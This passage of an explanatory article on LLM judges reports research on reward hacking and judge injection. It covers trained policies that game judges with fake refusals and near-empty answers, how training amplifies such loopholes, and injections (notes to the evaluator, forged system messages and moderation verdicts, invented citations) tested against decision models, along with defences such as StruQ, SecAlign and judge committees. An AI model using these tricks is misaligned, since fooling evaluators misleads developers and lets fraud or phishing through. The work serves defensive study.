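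The other two base models did worse on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the models. The deception also depended on how the training judge had learned. When the researchers trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores but not its reasoning, policies trained with those judges fooled only the training judge. The 4B judge trained this way agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the 4B judge that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning (85.1 versus 85.9). Policies trained with judges that had imitated shorter reasoning also scored lower with the reference judge.

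Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective, which is true if the aim is a high reference score. But a judge that copies another's reasoning probably copies its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy can also exploit the original. A developer who checks a trained model with a judge similar to the training judge may therefore get a reassuring score because the model has deceived both.

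### What a rule in the judge's prompt can do

In preliminary runs, policies had tended to write answers aimed at a high score, so the researchers added two safeguards to the judge's prompt. They marked where the candidate answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat everything between the markers as the answer. They also told the judge to check whether the answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to consider it very poor.

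After discovering the fake refusals, the researchers tried changing the prompt's format, content and structure. They wrote rules aimed at this pattern and put some of them in the system message, which developers train models to follow ahead of other text. The reference judge still failed to detect the pattern, although OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection in mind.

A rule like this tells the judge what to do about manipulation it has recognised. That can help with a crude command to award full marks, which a capable judge will probably notice but might otherwise excuse. The rule does little when the judge is deceived, because the judge applies it to its own mistaken reading of the answer. In the essay example, the reference judge looked for adversarial content as instructed, but found none because it believed the invented policy.

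The markers have the usual weakness that the policy can write a false ending inside them.

In training, the policy also adapts to the judge's rules. If the judge reliably penalises one trick, answers that use it lose reward, and training moves towards tricks that the rule doesn't catch. The rule may still have helped by blocking simpler manipulations or delaying the more elaborate one. Liu and colleagues did not compare training with and without it, so its benefit is unknown.

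Having the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two isn't a reliable fix either. The prompt for Arena-Hard's harder requests tells GPT-4.1 to do this, and the second policy still scored 86.2% on those requests.

### Near-empty answers that earned rewards

A policy can also exploit a judge with almost no text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just a heading or an opening phrase that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded them.

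The judge only had to say whether the policy's answer matched the correct answer, and its prompt contained both, along with the question. The researchers tested ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers as correct. The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one set of questions.

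| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not always safer: the average rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Having the judge reason step by step five times and taking a majority vote lowered the larger model's rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller model's to 40.4%.

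Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better for mathematics. On one set of competition problems, it cut the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 78.7% to 2.8%. Adding instructions often doesn't achieve this. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the question itself and then credits the policy with that solution, which it can't do without seeing the question. On a set of general reasoning questions, though, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and the judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

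Most of these judges are now old, but at least one newer judge has the same weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen judges released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer on 84.7% of them, though it rejected nearly all the other bad answers in the test. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each bad answer, including the punctuation mark, on at most 1.5% of the problems.

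### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem with extra training data. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they call Master-RMs, on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges rejected almost all of the near-empty answers in the tests, even though those answers did not appear in the training data. The judges did not become too strict either, as the 7B version agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

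Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested this protection against new short strings that ordinary models might plausibly write, which they found by automated search. A published Master-RM still made almost no mistakes on the original ten answers, but with the new strings it erred on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. A question counted as an error if any string in a large pool succeeded, so the rate for a typical string was lower. None of the strings fooled the model when they were added to full but incorrect solutions.

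They also tested whether retraining the judge helps during reinforcement learning, using a very small policy and a Qwen3-30B judge. They trained the policy on mathematics problems ten times with the original judge and ten times with a version fine-tuned to reject the strings from their search. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of the run's 8,000 answers. Five of the ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one. On a second set of problems, three runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one.

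Across both sets, 88% of the original judge's wrong approvals were for empty answers. The retrained judge almost never made this mistake, even though the retraining had focused mainly on other strings.

A judge can do well against known attack strings and still fail when used in training, as General-Verifier did. It erred on fewer than 4% of questions in Li and colleagues' search-based test, but all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, and the verifier made up the missing answer and approved it. Zhao and colleagues had measured much higher error rates for the same verifier, perhaps because they prompted it differently.

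### How training makes a rare error common

An invented example shows how selection magnifies a small flaw. Suppose a policy leaves 1% of its answers empty, and the judge accepts 80% of these. In a test on 500 of the policy's answers, the judge would wrongly approve about four empty ones, which looks minor.

Now suppose the questions are hard, so the judge accepts only 20% of the other answers. After each round, a simple training procedure discards the rejected answers and teaches the policy to produce the accepted ones in the same proportions. An empty answer is four times as likely to survive as any other, so the odds of an empty answer quadruple each round:

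| Round | Share of answers that are empty |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 39.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 5 | 91.2% |

Empty answers that the judge wrongly approves make up 0.8% of everything it reads at the start and about 73% after five rounds. The judge's accuracy on each kind of answer has not changed, but the policy now mostly produces the kind the judge gets wrong.

How fast empty answers spread depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. If the questions were easy and the judge accepted 70% of the other answers, the odds of an empty answer would grow by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, per round. After five rounds, less than 2% of the answers would be empty.

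Real training changes the policy much less at each step, but Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with GRPO. They describe each loophole by its exposure, the number of rewards it can be expected to earn per step at the start of training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers that use the loophole, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on those answers. With 256 answers per step, as in their experiments, the empty answers in the example would have an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2.

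Policies began to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. That loophole was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. The use of loopholes with an exposure below 1.92 never rose sharply in these runs, and all the exploitation happened on hard questions. On those questions, a wrongly accepted answer is often one of the few in its group to earn a reward, so it gets a larger advantage.

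These experiments do not measure how often such loopholes arise naturally. The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the patterns unprompted, so the researchers taught it to produce them before reinforcement learning began. The results show that a developer needs to examine the policy as well as the judge. A flaw in the judge does no harm in training if the policy's output never triggers it, but a less serious flaw that is triggered often may come to dominate that output.

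Blocking a known loophole may not solve the problem for long. In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited in an earlier run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

Optimisation can have this effect even without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to improve its score from a judge. The program found that the judge strongly favoured certain keywords, so it made the model begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. This raised the score, although the passage added no meaning. It also broke no rules.

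The developers had adjusted that judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small subset of cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set. The program therefore had many more errors to exploit than the 80% figure suggested. A tester can search for such errors before anyone relies on the judge, but an optimiser keeps searching for as long as it runs.

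## Judges that can return only probabilities

The judges in the training experiments wrote their verdicts as text, and some wrote out their reasoning first. With a decision model, the developer sends some material and a question with a fixed set of permitted answers, and the model returns only a probability for each answer. Such a judge has no tools and can't write text, so the developer can do very little to further restrict what it can do.

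Like any judge limited to pass or fail, a judge that returns only probabilities still produces the verdict, which is what the attacker wants to control. The restriction protects the verdict only if decision models also happen to be harder to mislead than judges that write. In tests so far, some decision models resist a simple injection as well as the best LLM judges do, while others are misled in up to half of cases.

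### How a decision model answers

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco startup, made this design popular when it released a model called Jev in September 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026), many others, including Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI, have since built models of the same kind.

Jev's input has two parts. The state holds the material Jev has to judge, such as a refund claim, and the questions ask about that state. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question:

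- A Noul is a yes-or-no question. Jev returns the probability that the answer is yes.
- A Choice offers a list of options. Jev returns a probability for each option.
- A Score asks Jev to place the state on a scale of ordered levels. Jev returns a probability for each level and a weighted score.

For example, if Jev gives a claim probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for levels 1, 2 and 3, the weighted score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5.

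Choice and Score answers also come with a confidence figure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, give the formula for a Choice:

confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

The confidence is (n × p_max − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and p_max is the largest probability. With four options and a largest probability of 0.7, it is (2.8 − 1)/3 = 0.6. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Because the confidence depends only on the probabilities, an injection that changes them can change the confidence too.

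Ordinary code then turns the probabilities into an action. The refund shop might pay every claim for which Jev gives "valid" a probability of 0.8 or more. An injection can then get a claim paid by raising that probability slightly, such as from 0.75 to 0.81.

This design removes some risks. Jev can't leak confidential material or write a misleading summary, and injected text can't change the question or add an answer that the developer didn't list. However, a decision model gives no reasons, so a reader has no quoted passage or stated fact to check against the claim. Jev 1.14 made one exception to returning only probabilities and figures calculated from them. It can also return the coordinates of a rectangle around something in an image, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains. TypeSafe describes this feature as suitable for prototypes.

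TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the sense that a model without text output can't invent a sentence, but it can still give a high probability to a wrong answer. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* points out that Jev can misclassify information and be fooled by adversarial attacks. TypeSafe's documentation also warns that adversarial content in the state can move Jev's answers, but Li and colleagues note that the documentation gives no measurements.

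### A note to the evaluator, tried on 14 decision models

Subramanian, a researcher at the data company Scale AI, compared 14 decision models with four LLM judges that write their verdicts: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. The injection test used 150 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which mainly tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, and 150 from LLMBar, which tests whether it can recognise an answer that follows instructions.

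The wrong answer in each pair included one of three additions: a note to the evaluator claiming that the answer had passed a check and should win, a fake system message ordering the judge to choose the answer, or a plain statement, written as part of the answer, that its author had double-checked it. Every judge had instructions to treat the answers as data and to ignore any claims about grading inside them.

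The table shows each addition's attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct verdicts that it reversed. In the first three columns, the judge compared the two answers directly. In the last column, the decision model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately.

| Judge | Note to evaluator | Forged system message | Claim of correctness | Note, with checklist |
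|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| d1-ultra | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| d1 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Clef | 17.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| DReX v1.5 | 17.7% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Span-02 | 20.2% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
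| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| DReX v2.0 | 27.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| Kev-4B | 32.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Clef-flash | 40.4% | 7.0% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | – |
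| Qwen3.5-4B (writes text) | 77.3% | 42.8% | – | – |

The note reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts of five decision models, rates statistically indistinguishable from those of the four LLM judges. For the other nine decision models, it reversed between 16.7% and 49.0%. It reversed none of DReX-Max's verdicts, but with roughly 260 verdicts tested, the model's true reversal rate could still be about 1%.

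Accuracy on ordinary items is a poor predictor of which group a model falls into. Mercury-Decide was the most accurate of the 14 on LLMBar, at 88.5%, but the note reversed almost half of its correct verdicts. Size doesn't explain the difference either. DReX-Max, pplx-decider and Clef all have 27 billion parameters, but their rates were 0.0%, 4.7% and 17.7%.

Good calibration doesn't protect a judge either. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. TypeSafe trains Jev for this property, and Jev had the lowest calibration error of any judge in the study, yet the note made 23.3% of its correct verdicts wrong. Calibration is an average over ordinary items, so it doesn't measure how a judge handles an attacker's items. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers at 90% and gets 900 of them right. An attacker then submits ten claims with injections,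 and the judge wrongly approves all ten at 90%. It is now right on 900 of 1,010 answers, or 89.1%, so it still looks almost perfectly calibrated. But a shop that treats "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance that a claim is honest would lose money on all ten.

### Whether the design itself is to blame

Kev-4B can be compared fairly directly with Qwen3.5-4B, a judge that writes text, because both use the same base model. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77.3% of Qwen's. Subramanian concludes that the weakness belongs mainly to small judges rather than to decision models as such, which is probably right about the design. Kev may have done better because it learned only to answer classification questions, whereas developers train chat models such as Qwen to follow all kinds of instructions.

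The claim about small judges is less certain. Among the Kev models, the note's success rate in direct comparisons rose with size, from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. The smallest model judges little better than chance, so its low figure is weak evidence, but the increase from 4 to 9 billion gives no sign that larger models resist the note better.

The forged system message was less effective than the note against most of the decision models. It imitated the markers of the chat format that Qwen models use, which probably helps explain why it reversed 42.8% of Qwen's correct verdicts. A judge that uses different markers may have treated them as odd punctuation. The low rates in that column are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would handle a forgery in its own format.

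The checklist results fit TypeSafe's advice that developers split a broad question into narrow ones and combine the answers in code. Subramanian used six general questions, such as whether the answer follows every instruction, and three to six more that Claude Haiku wrote for each request. The checklist cut the note's success rate from 23.3% to 4.9% against Jev and from 49.0% to 19.8% against Mercury-Decide, probably because a claim of overall correctness has little bearing on a narrow question such as whether the answer stays on topic.

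But the checklist made some models more vulnerable to the forged system message. DReX-Max's rate rose from 5.1% to 21.7%, Span-02's from 7.7% to 19.7%, and DReX v2.0's from 4.1% to 17.5%. An operator who chose the checklist because it worked against the note would have made these three judges worse at resisting another simple attack.

### Judges that mark the note down

The LLM judges often became more accurate when the wrong answer carried the note. Claude Haiku judged 74.6% of the pairs correctly without the note and 88.1% with it. In a set of 300 pairs, that is a rise from about 224 correct verdicts to about 264. Since the note also reversed about five correct verdicts, it must have corrected about 45 of the 76 that Haiku had got wrong.

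A judge that ignored the note, as its instructions required, would have scored about the same both times. Subramanian suggests that the judges treated the note as evidence against the answer it was attached to. The test always attached the note to the wrong answer, so distrusting that answer always favoured the right one. Judgment Integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, requires a verdict to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant text. Haiku failed this requirement in many of the cases where its accuracy improved. The attack success rate doesn't include these failures, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

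If a judge penalises any answer that contains a note to the evaluator, an attacker could plant such a note in a rival's answer. The study didn't attach notes to correct answers, so this is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Haiku changed about 60% of its wrong verdicts when the answer it had preferred contained the note. If it reacted to correct answers in the same way, a planted note would work far more often than a note in the attacker's own answer, which worked 2.3% of the time. The effect on correct answers would probably be smaller than 60%, since the pairs Haiku got wrong were probably close calls.

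An attacker also needs a way to put text in the rival's answer. Often there is none, but a product page may include customer reviews, and a supplier's bid may include documents from subcontractors. A human reviewer has already made the same mistake in peer review. Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because of a prompt that the conference's organisers had hidden in it.

It would be safer for a judge without tools to assess the answer as if the note weren't there, and for a person to investigate where the note came from. An author who tries to cheat arguably deserves to lose, and the risk of a penalty may deter others, but the judge has no way to find out who wrote the note.

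### Training a model to rank instructions by source

The low rates for the frontier judges are probably due in large part to training. Developers now train many models to rank instructions by source, so that an operator's instruction outranks one in a document. Li and colleagues cite two defences published in 2025, StruQ and SecAlign, which aim to make a model treat instructions and data differently.

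In StruQ, software puts the operator's instruction and the outside data in separate sections of the prompt, marks the sections with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data section contains an injected instruction and the correct response carries out only the operator's instruction. The model learns to follow instructions in the operator's section and ignore those in the data section.

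SecAlign adds a contrast. Each training example has an input x that contains an injection, a good response g that does the operator's task, and a bad response b that obeys the injection. Training lowers this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(g|x)/π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))])

Here π(g|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the good response, and π₀(g|x) is the probability that the original model gives it. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

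This works well against commands because the developer can easily write the bad response to train against, which is whatever the injection demanded. The developer has no such response for false content, because a true delivery date and a false one can appear in the same place in the same words.

Training could still help a little with content. For example, a model might learn that self-praise in an answer is weak evidence. Consistent with this, the plain claim of correctness reversed only 0.4% to 5.0% of the frontier judges' verdicts.

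Plain injection seems nearly solved for the strongest judges. The note reversed about one of Claude Opus's roughly 280 correct verdicts, whereas Opus gets 5.3% of JudgeBench pairs wrong with no attack. An operator worried mainly about a pasted command can reasonably use one of these judges with a clear rubric, and would do better to spend any remaining effort on the judge's ordinary mistakes.

That conclusion covers a narrow kind of attack. Subramanian wrote the three additions in advance and didn't adapt them to any judge. Subramanian describes them as the study's own perturbation of existing benchmarks, not an established injection test. In two further sets of results, one on invented citations and one on forged records, current frontier judges changed many more verdicts when the added text contained no command.

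### Invented citations and changes of tone

The citation test used 150 pairs from CALM, a public collection of answers that researchers had altered to expose biases in judges. In one set, they had added a made-up book reference, quotation or web address to the worse answer. Subramanian measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

The invented references changed about 30% of verdicts for every LLM judge, including Opus with reasoning switched on. That share includes wrong verdicts that became right, so it is not an attack success rate. Opus judged 89% of the original pairs correctly, and a reference to a book changed 31% of its verdicts. Even if all the wrong verdicts (11%) changed, at least 20 of the 31 percentage points came from correct ones. The reference therefore reversed at least 20/89, or about 22%, of Opus's correct verdicts. The note to the evaluator reversed 0.4%, although on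 different pairs.

The five decision models in this test did slightly better. References to books and web addresses changed about 17% to 28% of their verdicts, compared with 27% to 33% for the LLM judges. With 150 pairs, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Two models checked whether adding a reference to an answer had altered its content. In every set except the one with invented quotations, at least 83% of the answers passed as unaltered. Only 6% passed in that set, so the results for quotations are unreliable, but those for books and web addresses are not affected.

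Changes of tone had an even larger effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, frightened or sad changed between 58% and 91% of the LLM judges' verdicts. Two frontier judges, Opus and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, changed 91% of their verdicts when the better answer sounded angry. Decision models that compared the answers directly were also badly affected. The audit found that nearly all of these rewrites kept the substance of the answer, and excluding the others hardly changed the results.

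An attacker would struggle to exploit this effect, because the rewriting harmed the better answer, and people who submit a candidate answer can usually change only their own. When the worse answer was made more cheerful instead, the LLM judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts. The changed verdicts also may not all have been mistakes. The rubric put correctness first but included helpfulness, and a person asking for help might reasonably prefer an answer that doesn't shout.

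An invented citation is much more practical, because the attacker adds it to their own answer and no filter for instructions would catch it. A judge without tools can't check whether the cited source exists, but it still has to decide how much the citation should count.

### Forged verdicts in phishing detection

False content can also be a fake result from an earlier check. Li and colleagues tested this using 100 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, and 100 legitimate ones from a public collection. Jev 1.13, an earlier version than the one in the 14-model study, answered a Choice question with two options, "phishing" and "legitimate". Five LLM judges from the GPT and GLM families answered the same question and wrote their own probabilities.

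The strongest attack on Jev combined two forged records, each stating that an earlier moderation check had cleared the email. The table gives the attack's success rate on the phishing emails that each judge had caught without an attack.

| Judge | Phishing emails caught, out of 100 | Share of these that the forgery got through | Left after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 62 | 29% | about 44 |
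| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 33% | about 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 28% | about 44 |
| Three GLM judges | 77–81 | 8–11% | about 69–75 |

Jev did no worse than the two GPT judges, one of which is OpenAI's flagship model. Its 29% is 18 of 62 emails, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 40%, so the ranking of these three judges means little. Jev never changed its answer when the researchers sent the same email again, so almost none of the effect on it is random variation.

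Some kinds of statement worked much better than others. Each forged verdict, used alone, got 19% to 24% of the emails past Jev, while other false findings about the email got 10% to 13% through. Claims that relied only on authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% through. This roughly fits the distinction between commands and content, since a scan result would be useful evidence of whether an email is phishing if it were real, but an approval has no bearing on that question.

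Adding a sentence that called the email a training example and not a real attack could also get phishing past some judges. It had no effect on Jev, but the LLM judges missed up to 28% of the phishing emails they had previously caught. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, missed 62%. Its safety training evidently didn't make it robust to that kind of statement.

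GPT-5.6 Sol's 28% contrasts sharply with the 2.3% that GPT-5.6 lost to the note to the evaluator, although that note also claimed that someone had checked the content. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-5.6, but differences in the tests could also explain the gap. The 14-model study warned its judges about claims inside the answers, whereas Li and colleagues ran each system in its default configuration. A judge can also work out whether many of the JudgeBench answers are right, but it can't check an email that way. It has to weigh clues such as the sender, the links and the tone, and a forged scan result adds another clue. Running the phishing test with the warning would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

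Two features of the phishing test may exaggerate the danger to Jev. The test used one broad question, and TypeSafe recommends splitting such questions up. Some of the forgeries were also separate fields in the state, alongside the email. A sender who controls only the body of an email couldn't normally create such a field, because the developer's software would store the whole email as one piece of text. The result applies most directly to systems that let outsiders supply structured data, such as form entries or another program's output.

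Jev keeps the question separate from the state, but it cannot reliably identify which parts of the state came from the developer. If an attacker can write to a field, Li and colleagues advise developers not to pass it to Jev as trusted. A developer who has a real result from an earlier spam check can go further by keeping that result out of the state and using ordinary code to combine it with Jev's probability afterwards. Jev then has no need to read an earlier verdict, so the code can delete anything labelled as one from the incoming data before passing it to Jev.

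## Committees and other independent evaluators

If a developer combines Jev's probability with the result of a separate spam check, an attacker has to get past both. The second check helps more if it is independent, meaning that it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

Operators who want a second opinion often add more LLM judges and let them vote. A vote can correct a mistake that only one judge makes, but the judges usually all read the same text, so an injection reaches every one of them.

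### How much a vote can help

Suppose three judges each approve 20% of the bad items that carry a certain injection. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two of them approve such an item is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

The chance that all three approve it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause, such as a convincing forged record, misleads all three judges. In the other 90% they fail independently, each at a rate of one in nine, which keeps each judge's overall failure rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). At least two judges then approve 13.1% of the bad items, and all three approve 10.1%.

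The last column of the table assumes that each judge also wrongly rejects 10% of good items, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Bad items approved, independent failures | Bad items approved, one shared cause | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three judges | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% |
| All three judges | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% |

The shared cause hardly matters for a majority vote, but it removes most of the benefit of requiring all three judges to agree. If the refund shop receives 20 false claims of $200 a day, a single judge with these error rates costs it $800 a day. Requiring three approvals cuts the loss to $32 if the judges fail independently, but only to about $405 if they share the cause. Requiring three approvals also turns away up to 27.1% of honest customers. The share is lower if the judges tend to reject the same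 honest claims, but it can't fall below 10%.

The shop has to compare the judges' verdicts on the same items to find out which case it is in. Testing each judge separately would not distinguish the cases, because each judge approves 20% of the bad items in both.

### A committee experiment with older judges

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how well committees resist injections. They used three open and two commercial models to judge chatbot answers, answers to search queries, MT-Bench answers and computer code, with 50 items for each task.

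The researchers tried four attacks. The first was a plain command to give a high score. The second put a string of rare, long words before the command, an idea from the winning entry in a Kaggle competition. The third embedded the command in text relevant to the task. The fourth was a genetic search, which repeatedly altered and recombined attack texts and kept the ones that worked best on the judge.

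Maloyan and Namiot count an attack as successful if it moves a score by at least two points or reverses a comparison. Their success rates therefore include changes to verdicts that were already wrong. The table gives the results for the plain command and the search.

| Judge or committee | Plain command | Search-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
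| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Three models, mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| Five models, mixed | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4% | 19.3% |

Mixed committees of three models did better than committees of three similar models, by seven to nine percentage points on each of the four attacks, but hardly better than Claude 3 Opus alone. An operator who could afford Opus, the best single judge, would have gained little from a committee until it had five members.

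The larger committees' results are so good that they are hard to explain. If the five listed judges voted and failed independently, the plain command would win a majority about 49% of the time, because it fools three of them more than half the time each, but the reported figure for a mixed committee of five is 18.7%. A committee of seven must also include at least two judges that are not among the five. The committees may have contained stronger models, or the way they combined scores may have made a two-point change less likely. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stated membership, the finding that committees help is more trustworthy than the reported size of the effect.

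### What transfer between judges measures

Maloyan and Namiot also tested attacks that had worked on one judge against another. Between open models, the success rate was 50.5% to 62.6%, depending on the attack. From open to commercial models it was 22.4% to 35.2%, and between the two commercial models it was 20.8% to 31.8%.

They conclude from the high transfer rates between open models that the attacks exploit common vulnerabilities. Their figures barely support this. If two judges tended to fail on the same items, an attack that had fooled one should succeed more often than average on the other. The plain command succeeded 62.6% of the time when transferred between open judges and 61.4% of the time on open judges in general. For the command preceded by rare words, the two rates were 50.5% and 50.6%, and for the command embedded in relevant text, both were 61.0%. The open judges were easy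 to fool, but an attack's success on one of them barely helped predict its success on another.

The search-based attack weakened from an average of 68.1% on open judges to 58.3% after transfer, probably because the search fits the text to one judge.

A low transfer rate is reassuring only if the attacker has to guess what text will work. An attacker who can query the whole committee can search for text that wins its vote, much as JudgeDeceiver optimised its suffix so that the judge would pick the attacker's response from any position in the list.

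### The same figures in a later thesis

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis (Maloyan, 2026), again reports that attacks transfer between open models at rates of 50.5% to 62.6% and ranks committees as the most effective defence. Both findings come from the 2025 experiment, so they describe Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. The thesis gives wider margins of error than the earlier paper. The search-based attack's success rate against the committee of seven is 19.3%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points rather than 2.5.

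According to the thesis, the attack success rate for committees of five to seven models is 47 to 55 percentage points lower than for Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge tested, and 16 to 24 points lower than for Claude 3 Opus.

The thesis also sets committees beside three single defences: a perplexity filter, a filter for injected instructions, and a classifier trained to recognise attacks. It lists attack success rates of 58.4%, 63.7% and 67.5% against them, and 42.1% against all three together. In the 2025 paper, however, these same numbers are evasion rates, meaning the share of attacks that a filter failed to flag. An attack that gets past a filter must still fool the judge. The search-based attack fooled the five judges 58.6% of the time on average, so a rough estimate of its success against all three filters and one judge is

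0.421 × 0.586 = 0.247, or about 25%.

That is close to the 26.8% for a committee of five, and three small filters cost far less to run than four extra judges. The estimate assumes that attacks that evade the filters fool the judge as often as other attacks do, which nobody has checked.

Maloyan discusses why committees might work even though their members are easily fooled. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, adding independent voters makes the majority more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Gemma-3-4B resisted the search-based attack only 26% of the time, so the attack would win a majority of three such judges 83% of the time if they failed independently.

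The thesis therefore doesn't rely on the theorem. Maloyan instead hypothesizes that an attack tailored to one architecture works less well on others, so the remaining judges can outvote the one it fools. This is plausible for the search-based attack, but it doesn't explain why committees also did so well against the plain command, which wasn't tailored to any judge.

### Judges from different companies share mistakes

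Evidence about ordinary mistakes suggests that LLM judges are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

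Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Replacing each member of a committee with a more accurate model may therefore reduce the committee's mistakes but increase the proportion that its members share.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

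Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

For a judge that only approves or rejects, agreement on the wrong answer is automatic, since each item has just one wrong verdict. What matters is how often the judges are wrong on the same items. Two later papers measured this and expressed it as an effective number of judges:

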